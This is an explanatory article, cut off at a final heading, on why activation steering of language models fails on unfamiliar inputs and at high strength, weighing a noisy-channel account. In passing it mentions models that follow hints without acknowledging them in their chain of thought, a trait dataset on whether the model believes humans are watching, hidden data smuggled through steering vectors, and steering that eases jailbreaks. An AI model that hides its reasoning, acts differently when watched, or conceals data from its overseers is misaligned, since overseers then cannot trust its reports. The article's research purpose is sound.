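# Why activation steering fails at high strength and on unfamiliar inputs, and whether a noisy-channel model explains it

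## What is activation steering, and how is it like sending a signal through a noisy channel?

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by adding a vector to its internal state as it produces text. A vector is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. Adding a vector for cheerfulness should make the output more cheerful, and subtracting it should make the output less so. The method leaves the user's prompt and the model's weights unchanged, so it needs no retraining, and sometimes a handful of example texts is enough. Researchers have used it on sentiment, truthfulness and the refusal of harmful requests, so it interests people who work on AI safety as well as those who want finer control over style.

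Steering also fails often enough to need explaining. On prompts unlike those used to build the vector, it can have no effect or the opposite of the intended one. At high strength it badly degrades the text. It can also change behaviour that it was not meant to affect. One family of explanations treats the vector as a signal sent through a noisy channel, distorted by errors in the vector, overlap between the model's internal directions, and filtering in the network. A rival explanation is that steering pushes the network into states its training never covered, where it may not behave sensibly.

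### The residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation, written h. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) says the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The paper calls it "a communication channel" because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless another layer removes it.

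In each layer, attention moves information from one token position to another, and a feedforward network processes each position separately. Before each of these two parts, a normalisation step rescales a copy of h to a standard size, so the layers respond to the direction of h and hardly at all to its length. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the activation into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

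### Making a steering vector and adding it

Steering replaces the activation at a chosen layer with a shifted one:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a fixed direction, and α is the steering strength, the number that multiplies v. The usual recipe for v is the difference of means. Run the model on texts that show the behaviour and on texts that do not, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the second average from the first:

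v = μ₊ − μ₋

Suppose the residual stream has only three dimensions, and the average activation is (3, 1, 2) for happy texts and (1, 1, 1) for neutral texts. The "joy" vector is the difference, (2, 0, 1). If a new prompt about filling in a tax form produces the activation (4, −3, 0), steering with α = 1 changes it to (6, −3, 1), and every later layer works from the shifted value.

The same α can change activations slightly in one model and greatly in another, because activations differ in length between models and between layers. Relative strength, written c, corrects for this by dividing the length of the added vector αv by the typical length of the activation it is added to. In the example, αv has length 2.24 and the activation has length 5, so c is about 0.45. Steerability is how fast the model's preference for the target answer rises as α rises. Text quality is whether the steered output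 stays fluent, on topic and free of repetition.

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simplest form of the recipe. Earlier methods for steering a language model from the inside searched for each vector by numerical optimisation or trained a separate classifier to guide the steering. Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the difference by an injection coefficient (the α of the formula above) and added the result to the stream. The model then continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, a vector for weddings steered more than 90% of completions onto the topic when added at the best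 layer, against about 2% without it. The effect grew as the vector was added at later layers, up to layer 6, and then declined.

That work already showed that steering can make text less fluent. Steering OPT, an older open model, away from toxic language lowered its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised its disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8. With LLaMA-3 both changes were small. Toxicity fell from 0.114 to 0.108, and disfluency rose from 6.3 to 6.7. Turner and colleagues also tested general knowledge and reported that steering preserved it. They chose the strength and the layer by trying out values, as people often still do.

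### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

On the standard account, adding an arrow v changes a model's behaviour because networks represent many properties as directions in activation space. Each of these directions is called a feature and represents one property, such as "this text is in French" or "the writer is pleased". An activation is then roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, and adding v raises the weight on some of them. This hypothesis has a lot of support, but it also has known exceptions. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that features can also lie along curved shapes, which no single straight shift can follow.

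Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Because a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, some features must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra ones at overlapping angles. Overlap causes interference, in which activity on one feature gives a false reading on another. How much this matters depends on how the features are read out. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two features share one dimension, a purely linear readout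 leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained, while a readout with a simple threshold recovers both almost perfectly if they are seldom active together.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network used to undo the overlap. It is trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction matches one feature. Each direction can also serve as a steering vector. This has only partly worked. Shi and colleagues report that an autoencoder may split one feature across several directions, and Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, that even simple baselines steered better than sparse autoencoders.

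### Two meanings of "off-distribution"

Papers on steering often blame failure on a model being "off-distribution", a term that covers two situations. One is an unfamiliar input, which is a prompt unlike those used to build or tune the steering vector. The other is an unnatural activation, which is an internal state unlike those that ordinary text produces in the model.

An input can be unfamiliar without the steered activation being abnormal, and the reverse can also happen. If we build a joy vector from English diary entries and apply it at low strength to a tax form, the input is unfamiliar, but the shifted activation may look just like one that a cheerful letter about taxes would have produced. If we instead steer one of those same diary entries at α = 50, the input is familiar, but the activation lies far outside the range that text produces.

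Steering can produce unnatural activations even at modest strength, so lowering the strength doesn't reliably prevent them. Abdullaev and colleagues draw a case in which the activations that show the wanted behaviour form two separate clusters, with the starting activations between them. The difference of means then points into the gap between the clusters, where no natural activation lies, and no choice of α reaches either cluster. Their drawing illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs in real models.

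The noisy-channel account applies mainly to unfamiliar inputs and to weak or misdirected signals. The rival account attributes steering failures to unnatural activations. A test can't distinguish between the two accounts if it changes the input or signal and also changes how natural the activations are.

### The channel analogy, part by part

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), which founded information theory, divides a communication system into five parts: a source that produces a message, a transmitter that turns it into a signal, a channel that carries the signal, a receiver that recovers the message, and a destination. Noise disturbs the signal on the way. Steering fits this scheme as follows.

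| In a communication system | In activation steering |
|---|---|
| Source and transmitter (the sender) | The person steering, who picks a behaviour and turns it into a vector |
| Signal | The added vector αv |
| Power | The length of αv (strictly its square, since power in Shannon's sense is squared amplitude) |
| Channel | The residual stream, from the steered layer onward |
| Noise | Everything else in the activation |
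| Crosstalk, one line heard on another | Interference between overlapping features |
| Receiver | The later layers |
| Destination | The text that comes out |

The comparison is reasonable because the residual stream already carries messages between layers. *Talking Heads* traced a mechanism in two language models and found that layers write features into small subspaces of the stream, and later layers read them from there. Steering adds a vector αv to the same stream. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a formula that splits the effect on the logits into the direct contribution of αv, which the stream carries straight through to the end, and a remainder that covers every other effect.

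Noise can enter at three places. The first is the making of the vector. If the happy texts in the example are also chattier than the neutral ones, part of v stands for chattiness, and averaging over a small set of examples leaves random error. The second is the state to which the vector is added. This state already contains activity from the prompt, here the tax form, and that activity varies between prompts and may already point towards joy or away from it. The third is the layers that process the sum. They may respond unevenly to the same push, or shrink it through error correction, which suppresses small disturbances while letting real features through.

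Engineers describe such a situation with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the size of the wanted difference relative to unwanted variation. A steering vector's SNR depends on which variation counts as noise. This could be variation among the example texts or variation between prompts, and a vector can have a high SNR by one measure and a low SNR by the other.

### Where steering departs from Shannon's channel

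Hiss on a telephone line carries nothing useful, so drowning it out only helps. In a steered model, the "noise" is the model's own computation, which holds the user's question, the grammar of the current sentence and the topic of the conversation. If steering toward joy drowned all of that out, the model would lose the information it needs to write a coherent, relevant reply.

This noise also differs from the random noise that the theory assumes. Shannon distinguished noise, which varies by chance, from distortion, in which the same transmitted signal always produces the same received signal. A transformer given the same prompt and the same vector computes the same logits every time, so much of what goes wrong in steering is closer to distortion. The person steering could also read h before adding v, whereas a telegraph operator could not read static in advance. The rest of the activation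 acts as noise mainly because v is fixed and does not adjust for it. This noise also becomes dependent on the signal, while the simplest version of the theory requires the two to be independent. Once a steered model has written a cheerful sentence, that sentence becomes part of the input for the next one and shifts the background towards the signal.

The receiver in Shannon's system ordinarily reverses the transmitter's operation. In his scheme for approaching the best possible rate, it stores a codebook of every permitted signal and picks the closest match to what it receives. *Semantic Communication* (2025), a theoretical treatment of messages that carry meaning, argues that when sender and receiver do not fully share this codebook, a message can arrive correctly and still be misinterpreted. Steering has this mismatch from the start, because training fitted the later layers to the signals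 that earlier layers send, not to αv. The difference of means is only a guess at one entry in the later layers' codebook, which no one has seen.

The departure with the largest practical consequences concerns power. For a channel of bandwidth W, with signal power P and steady random noise of power N, Shannon derived the greatest rate at which information can pass with as few errors as one likes:

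C = W log₂((P + N)/N)

With P equal to N, each unit of bandwidth can carry one bit per second, and with P fifteen times N it can carry four. The gain slows down, but more power never reduces capacity. In steering, more power can do harm, because a strong signal changes the receiver. Normalisation alone can cause this. Suppose, as a simplification, that it divides the activation by its length, and that the second coordinate in the joy example, −3, carries the topic of tax. Without steering, the next layer receives that coordinate as −3/5, or −0.6. The joy vector has a zero there, so adding it leaves the −3 unchanged. But at α = 10 the activation becomes (24, −3, 10), with a length of about 26, and the layer receives the topic as −0.11, roughly a fifth of its former size. A telephone would behave the same way if it turned down every other voice on the line whenever one caller shouted. Shannon's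 formula doesn't include this effect, so an account of steering that borrows the formula has to add a separate limit on power.

### How much of the analogy is mathematics?

The noisy-channel account of steering is an analogy, and researchers have made only some of its parts precise. No published work appears to give a full channel model, with a noise distribution, a constraint on the signal and a capacity for changing behaviour. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026) comes closest. It treats a language model's hidden state as a signal plus Gaussian noise and obtains Shannon's logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. But it uses this to explain how efficiently models learn from training data, and it describes measuring the ratio directly inside a language model as intractable.

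Two parts of the analogy, variation between inputs and crosstalk, have a mathematical form for steering. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) considers using one fixed vector when the ideal correction differs from prompt to prompt. In a simplified quadratic model, the best fixed vector recovers a share of the correction equal to SNR/(1 + SNR), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal is the average correction and the noise is its variation across prompts. The vector therefore recovers half the correction at a ratio of 1 and 90% at a ratio of 9. For crosstalk, *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines the harm as unintended change along feature directions other than the target. It derives the shift that keeps the expected squared change small, with weights taken from the model's ordinary activations.

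Capacity is less clearly defined. Shi and colleagues list seven different quantities that go by that name in the literature on superposition. Some experiments measure how much a single vector can carry. In *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), an optimised steering vector made a model reproduce random sequences of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) got Llama-3.1-8B to reconstruct texts of 1,568 tokens, but with a trained vector at the model's input rather than one added in the middle layers. *Your Model Is Leaking* (2026) measured 3.4 to 3.9 bits per injected vector for hidden data that had to leave the visible output almost unchanged.

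None of these numbers measures how much behaviour a steering vector can convey. They come from vectors built to carry particular data, while a joy vector has to work on unseen prompts and leave the rest of the answer intact. If anything, they suggest that limited channel capacity is not the problem. One vector can specify dozens of arbitrary tokens when an optimiser has tuned it against the receiver, and "be more cheerful" is a much smaller message. The difference of means involves no such tuning.

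Steering can also be modelled with control theory instead of communication theory. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows that popular steering methods correspond to proportional controllers, which correct a system in proportion to its distance from a target, as a simple thermostat valve does. This model leads to stability guarantees and a new steering method, which outperformed existing ones in the paper's tests across several model families.

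## How well do steering vectors carry over to unfamiliar inputs?

Steering vectors often keep working when the prompt changes, but the size of the effect is hard to predict. Even on familiar prompts, the same vector can push some answers in the intended direction and others in the opposite direction. Most of the evidence comes from moderate strengths, where models still write fluently, so these failures differ from the damage that very strong steering causes.

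### Variation from one input to the next

Early papers on steering mostly reported a vector's average effect on prompts like those used to create it. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each prompt. They steered two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of which test for a trait such as a desire for power, an interest in music or a willingness to accept new goals.

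Each question had two answers, labelled A and B, and only one showed the trait. Tan and colleagues built a vector for each dataset by the difference of means and added it at the last token of the prompt. They measured the model's preference as the logit of the trait's label minus the logit of the other label. They did this at seven strengths α from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to preference against strength. The slope of the line is the steerability. If the preference climbs steadily from −2 at α = −1 to 2 at α = 1, the steerability is 2. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

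For every trait, steerability varied widely between questions and was negative for some. On several datasets, the worst of those tested, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect for "almost 50% of inputs". A reversed effect doesn't necessarily change the answer, since a preference that falls from 3 to 2.5 still produces the same label. These questions were of the same kind as those used to build the vector, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the result.

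Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Some vectors worked much better when the answer showing the trait was labelled B, and others when it was labelled A. Tan and colleagues had split the labels evenly in the data used to build the vectors, which should have cancelled this preference, but it remained. It explained much of the variation on some datasets and little on others. It also helps explain the "almost 50%", because a vector that only pushed towards B would help on half of an evenly split dataset and hurt on the other half.

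*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a vector points along the difference between two answer labels in the model's final matrix. Steering then amounts to adding a fixed bonus to one label's score, so a rise in "right" answers is no evidence that the model's behaviour has changed. The paper leaves measuring how closely real vectors fit this description to future work.

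The variation that labels do not explain matters more for the noisy-channel account. If the later layers were linear, a fixed vector would change each label's logit by the same amount on every prompt. Errors in the vector could weaken or reverse the effect, but they would do so on every question with the same labelling. The variation that labels do not explain must therefore come from later layers responding differently to the same vector on different prompts. In Shannon's terms, this is closer to distortion at the receiver than to random noise in the signal.

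Changing the type of prompt used to produce a steering vector doesn't make its effects consistent across inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and was often reversed. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a forum post that discusses the results of Tan and colleagues, reports that many behaviours stayed unsteerable at every layer and strength tried.

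### Adding a sentence to the prompt

To test steering vectors on unfamiliar prompts, Tan and colleagues added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the trait. For a dataset about whether the model thinks humans are watching it, the sentence was "You believe you are being watched by humans" or its negation. They put it either in the system message, which sets the model's general instructions, or before the user's question. Then they built a vector with one version of the prompt and applied it with another. In the hardest cases, they built the vector with a system message that encouraged the trait and applied it with a user instruction that discouraged it, or the reverse.

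Traits that were easy to steer with the original prompt mostly stayed easy to steer with the changed one. The rank correlation between the two prompts was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, where 1 would mean that the order of traits stayed the same. Rank correlation does not measure the size of the effect, and the vectors were weaker on average with changed prompts, particularly in Qwen. Vectors also carried over somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This limits their usefulness, because people usually steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

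This is fairly good news for steering, but the change was mild. Only a sentence was new, while the questions, the two-answer format and the trait stayed the same. Moving from multiple-choice questions to an email or a long conversation is a much larger change.

### Repeating the recipe on other models

Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models they tested, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found much larger differences between models.

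Of the three methods, only function vectors are added in the way described so far. A function vector comes from running the model on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into French. The method averages the output of each of the most influential attention heads (the separate units that make up attention), sums these averages and adds the result to the residual stream on a prompt without examples. A task vector is a whole activation from a run with worked examples, and it replaces the activation in the new run. DoLa, the third method, compares the next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen in between. It uses no vector and is meant to make answers more factual.

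Da Silva and colleagues tested the two vector methods on 11 simple tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared the steered model's accuracy with no examples in the prompt to its accuracy with five. The table gives the share of model and task combinations that passed each threshold.

| Share of five-example accuracy recovered | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, after a search | Task vector |
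|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| More than 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| More than 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| More than 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The search covered every layer, strengths from 0.5 to 64 and between 2 and 1,024 attention heads. It more than doubled the share of combinations that recovered 90% of the accuracy, so the default settings caused many of the apparent failures. But nearly a quarter of the combinations still recovered less than half, and these figures are optimistic because they use the best result from each search. The best layer differed between models and between tasks, and Da Silva and colleagues found no difference in architecture that explained which models responded.

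DoLa did worse. Da Silva and colleagues ran it on ten models with TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On questions with a single correct option, accuracy rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. The first Llama model, the only one of the ten in the original DoLa study, improved from 26% to 32%, while Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. DoLa assumes that facts emerge gradually through the layers. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing with earlier layers did little to separate them.

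These experiments rebuilt every vector for every model, so they test whether the method for building vectors works on other models, not whether an existing vector still works on unfamiliar prompts. They also don't contradict Tan and colleagues outright, because the same traits can be easiest to steer in two models even if one model responds much more weakly to all of them.

### Poor transfer, or a setting that resists steering?

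*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a vector that loses its effect in a new setting has transferred poorly. It compares vectors built elsewhere with vectors built in the new setting. Three models answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint towards a wrong answer, such as an appeal to the opinion of a Stanford professor. Models often follow such a hint without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. The steering vectors are meant to make the models mention the hint.

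Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. With the professor hint, the share of its reasoning texts that mentioned the hint rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU (a broad exam), by 10 on BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and by 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science). Gemma-3 4B hardly changed on any of the three. The method used to build the vector made little difference. On MMLU, four methods produced gains of 24 to 28 points in the largest model, including one whose target text named no particular hint.

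Nguyen and colleagues then took difference-of-means vectors built in one setting and applied them in another. A transferred vector's effect correlated strongly with the effect of a vector built in the new setting (0.87 across types of hint and 0.97 across datasets), but barely with its own effect in the original setting (0.11 and 0.22). In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from BBH and MMLU had no positive effect on those datasets but worked on GPQA.

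Suppose a steering vector built on MMLU raises the score by 26 points there but by only 6 on GPQA. If a vector built on GPQA also gains only 6 points on GPQA, the MMLU vector works as well there as the local one. Collecting better examples from GPQA wouldn't help, because the model responds less to this kind of steering on GPQA. In the channel analogy, the gain is smaller because the receiver responds weakly to the signal, not because the signal was lost on the way.

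A steering vector's failure on unfamiliar inputs therefore shows poor transfer only if a vector built on those inputs does better. Tan and colleagues used the same comparison in one of their measures, which divides the steerability of a vector carried over from another prompt by that of a vector built with the new prompt.

The correlations are less reliable than they look. The local and imported vectors shared test questions and an unsteered baseline, so chance errors affected both in the same way. When Nguyen and colleagues used separate halves of the questions, the correlations with the local vector's effect fell to about 0.41 across hints and 0.75 across datasets. Correcting for the extra noise in the smaller samples made both consistent with a perfect correlation, but the correction was imprecise for hints. Only one model responded strongly, so a few large effects probably account for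 much of the pattern. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the layer separately for each setting, which may explain some of the differences between datasets.

A drop in a steering vector's effect on unfamiliar inputs is hard to interpret without a vector built from those inputs for comparison. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing styles and tuned them on short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. They then used the vectors to steer two models as they wrote summaries and emails. Many styles weakened, especially in summaries, but tweet style, one of the ten weakest in both models on the short questions, became much stronger. The researchers did not build vectors from summaries or emails, so the drops could come from the vectors or from the models' tendency to keep summaries impersonal.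 One AI judge scored the short answers and another scored the longer texts, so part of the gap may also come from differences in scoring.

### The same numbers, spelled out

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report a much clearer case of a vector whose effect depends on the form of the input. They mainly study subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on text unrelated to the trait. They wanted to know whether a single steering vector could reproduce what the student had learned.

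The task was to predict the output of a small neural network with random weights that turns four integers into four others. Dubiński and colleagues used an optimiser, instead of the difference of means, to train a steering vector on 48,000 solved examples. They added the vector to one layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at the last token of the prompt. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions explain. Always guessing the average scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0.

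| Test inputs | Steering vector | Student | Teacher | Simple linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New integers | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Integers plus one half | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Integers written as words | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

The vector did as well as the student on new integers. It did worse than a simple linear formula on inputs halfway between integers, and worse than guessing the average when the integers were written as English words, even though the numbers and correct answers were unchanged. Part of that last drop reflects the harder format, since the teacher, whose weights had been retrained on the task, also lost almost half its score. But the vector lost all of the skill, while the teacher and the student kept some of it.

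All three tests used the same vector, so the loss didn't come from new errors in making it. The optimiser had found a vector that helped when the model was processing digits but was useless when it was processing number words. A second task, counting letters in a list of words, showed the same limit. A trained vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8% when the correct count was between 0 and 10, the range used in training. For counts from 11 to 15, accuracy with the vector was 0%, compared with 11.1% for the best student.

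Computing an arbitrary function is very different from making a model more cheerful, so these results may exaggerate the problem for ordinary steering. They may also reflect how the vector was made, because optimisation can fit a vector to anything that improves the score on its training examples, including quirks of their format. Nguyen and colleagues tested transfer only with difference-of-means vectors, so the two studies don't conflict.

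### Steering one value and moving others

A test on human values gives further reason to treat optimised vectors separately. Schwartz's psychological theory of basic human values arranges values in a circle, where neighbours such as benevolence and universalism support each other and opposite values such as self-direction and conformity conflict. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 20 values with seven steering methods, steered a model towards one value at a time and measured its answers on the other 19.

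The methods did about equally well on the value they targeted but differed in how they affected other values, which a test of the target value alone would have missed. Four methods derived from differences between activations, including the difference of means, produced vectors whose arrangement partly matched the circle, with rank correlations of up to 0.51 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. Steering with these vectors tended to strengthen neighbouring values and weaken opposing ones. Three methods that fit the vector to the desired answers showed no significant match and shifted related values less predictably.

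Across methods, the match with the circle predicted changes in other values only slightly better than success on the target did. The match was also weaker in the version of the model trained to follow instructions, where the best correlation was 0.33. Abootorabi and colleagues sampled 200 pairs of answers per value and held out a tenth for testing, so they measured each value's accuracy on only about 20 questions.

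Vectors for moral concepts can work on material quite different from the text used to build them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), vectors built from short moral scenarios controlled 14 models' answers to a separate moral questionnaire.

### Four outcomes that count as failure

Papers use "failure" for at least four outcomes. The table shows how each might look if a researcher measured steerability on just four prompts.

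| Outcome | Steerability on four prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Reverse effect | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| Effect on some inputs only | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Effect with side effects | 1, 1, 1, 1, but another behaviour changes too | 1 |

A vector with strong but opposite effects can have the same average score as one with no effect. For example, scores of 2, 2, −2 and −2 average 0. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, steering Gemma-3 12B on GPQA with the professor hint made 22% of its reasoning texts start mentioning the hint and 16% stop. The reported gain was the difference, 6 points.

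When a steering vector has no effect in a new setting, the cause may be the vector or the setting. Building a second vector in that setting helps to tell which. If the second vector works, the problem was the original vector. If neither works, the setting may be hard to steer in, or the method used to build the vectors may be wrong for that behaviour.

If a steering vector has the opposite of its intended effect on nearly every prompt, that suggests a systematic cause, such as an unintended difference between the examples used to build it. Random error is a less likely cause because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the useful one. Random error therefore mostly weakens the signal and rarely reverses it.

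Estimating a steering vector more precisely may not help if it works on only some inputs, because different prompts may need different changes to their activations, as they do in the simplified model behind the formula SNR/(1 + SNR).

Measuring the steerability of the target doesn't reveal side effects, so researchers have to test other behaviours, as Abootorabi and colleagues did with the other 19 values. Some side effects may be welcome, since a person who wants a model to value benevolence may not mind if it also values universalism. Others are dangerous. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering towards some behaviours makes models easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests).

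## What happens as steering gets stronger?

As steering strength rises, the target behaviour usually becomes more common, then the text starts to lose coherence, and at extreme strengths the output no longer depends on the prompt. Researchers have known since the first steering papers that a middle range works best. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Magamed Taimeskhanov, Samuel Vaiter and Damien Garreau, ICML 2026) derives this pattern mathematically and checks it on real language models.

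### A model simple enough to solve

The derivation starts from a toy language model whose vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, each representing one concept. In the paper's example, the groups are lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters. Every context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one group, but the next token can come from any group. A token has one probability after any context from its own group and a lower one after any other context.

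The toy model gives each context an activation h, and a matrix W turns h into logits. It has no attention, feedforward networks or normalisation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities exactly match those in its data. The steering vector v is the mean activation over contexts that belong to the target concept minus the mean over contexts that do not.

Real texts mix concepts, and a concept such as honesty is not a list of words. In return for these simplifications, the effect of α has an exact formula. Each token z has a log-odds score M(z), which is the average logarithm of its probability in the positive contexts minus the same average in the negative contexts. The score is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Steering changes the probability of z after context c to

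p_α(z | c) = p(z | c) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′ | c) · exp(αM(z′))

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to 1. Steering therefore multiplies each token's original probability by a factor that grows or shrinks exponentially with α.

Suppose that only four words can come next on the tax form, and that we add the joy vector. With invented numbers, the formula gives these probabilities:

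| Next word | Log-odds M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delighted | 2 | 1% | 11% | 46% | 92% |
| pleased | 1 | 4% | 16% | 25% | 7% |
| fine | 0 | 25% | 36% | 21% | 1% |
| owed | −1 | 70% | 37% | 8% | 0% |
| Average log-odds, weighted by probability | | −0.64 | 0.00 | 1.09 | 1.92 |

### Most words peak and then fade

"Pleased" is a joyful word, but it loses probability between α = 2 and α = 4. A word's probability rises only while its log-odds exceed the weighted average in the bottom row. Stronger steering raises that average by moving probability towards words with high log-odds. The average exceeds the log-odds of "fine" from about α = 1 and those of "pleased" from just before α = 2. Only the word with the highest log-odds keeps gaining probability, and only the word with the lowest loses it throughout.

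Target words have higher scores than other words, so their probabilities always peak at higher steering strengths. Over some range of strengths, unrelated words are already becoming less likely while target words are still becoming more likely. Beyond that range, the model chooses from fewer and fewer words, even among those that fit the target. The peaks also depend on the context, so no single α is best for every prompt.

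### The target concept follows an S-curve

The combined probability of the two joyful words rises from 5% to just over a quarter, then to 71% and 99%. If F is the total probability of the target concept, its slope is

dF/dα = F(1 − F) · g

where g is the gap between the average log-odds of the target words and those of all other words. The product F(1 − F) is small when F is near 0 or 1 and largest when F is one half. The curve therefore starts slowly, steepens and flattens out. Since g is always positive for the target concept, F rises at every strength.

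The curve is a standard S-shape only if g stays constant. When g varies, it stretches some parts of the curve and compresses others, so the theorem gives stronger support for the claim that the target concept keeps rising than for any particular curve shape.

Every other concept eventually fades to zero, though some, like "fine", rise first. The paper's commentary says some of these concepts return to their unsteered level, but its formula and proof give zero. Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier predicted that other concepts would stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the difference comes partly from Park's assumptions, including that concept directions are at right angles to each other.

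### Weak steering is cheap

The usual measure of a language model's overall performance is cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For small α, steering changes the loss by approximately

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

Var(M) is the variance of the log-odds over possible next tokens, weighted by their probability and averaged over contexts. The formula has no term proportional to α because training has brought the loss to its minimum, where its slope is zero.

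Steering works by favouring some plausible words over others, but this also degrades the output. A vector that gave every plausible word the same score would have zero variance, so it would neither steer the model nor degrade its output.

When steering is weak, its benefit grows in proportion to α, while the loss it adds grows with α². In the four-word example, α = 0.1 raises the probability of a joyful word by 1 percentage point and the loss by 0.002. Doubling α to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain in probability, to 2.2 points, and quadruples the added loss, to 0.008. Stronger steering therefore adds more loss for each point of probability gained.

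Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". Their proof covers the average loss on text that the model has learned perfectly, not performance on every task. A joy vector could lower the loss on thank-you letters, and the letter-counting vector that Dubiński and colleagues trained raised accuracy on its own task. Real models also fit their data imperfectly, and further training moves chat models away from ordinary web text, so their loss is only approximately flat near zero steering strength.

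### At extreme strength the prompt drops out

The toy model lacks normalisation, which matters most when α is large. For a real transformer, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as α goes to plus or minus infinity,

logits → LN(±v)Wᵀ

Here LN is the normalisation after the last layer, and Wᵀ is the final matrix. The prompt doesn't appear in the formula. Normalisation bounds what each later layer adds to the residual stream, however large α becomes. The added vector αv keeps growing with α and eventually outweighs everything else. The final normalisation then removes the length of αv and leaves only its direction.

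In the three-dimensional example, steering the tax-form activation (4, −3, 0) with α = 1,000 gives (2004, −3, 1000), which points almost exactly along the joy vector (2, 0, 1). The activation for any other prompt would point the same way. If the vector is added at every token position, the model draws each new word from the same set of probabilities. The loss then levels off because the output cannot become any less related to the prompt.

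Subtracting a joy vector at extreme strength produces whichever tokens have the highest logits for −v, and these need not be sad. In the paper's tests at α = −200, the most likely tokens had nothing to do with the steered concept.

In channel terms, steering is useful at weak to moderate strength, where the signal makes the target words more likely and the prompt still determines most of the rest of the output. At higher strength, the signal overloads the channel, crowding out the prompt's information and then the variety among the target words. Finally, the channel saturates, and the output carries only the signal and does not change as power increases.

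Overload and saturation can both occur without any error in the vector. The toy model shows overload even though its vector is measured perfectly and it has no later layers that an unnatural activation could disrupt. A fall in text quality at high strength is therefore not enough to favour either the noisy-channel account or its rival.

### Tests on eleven models

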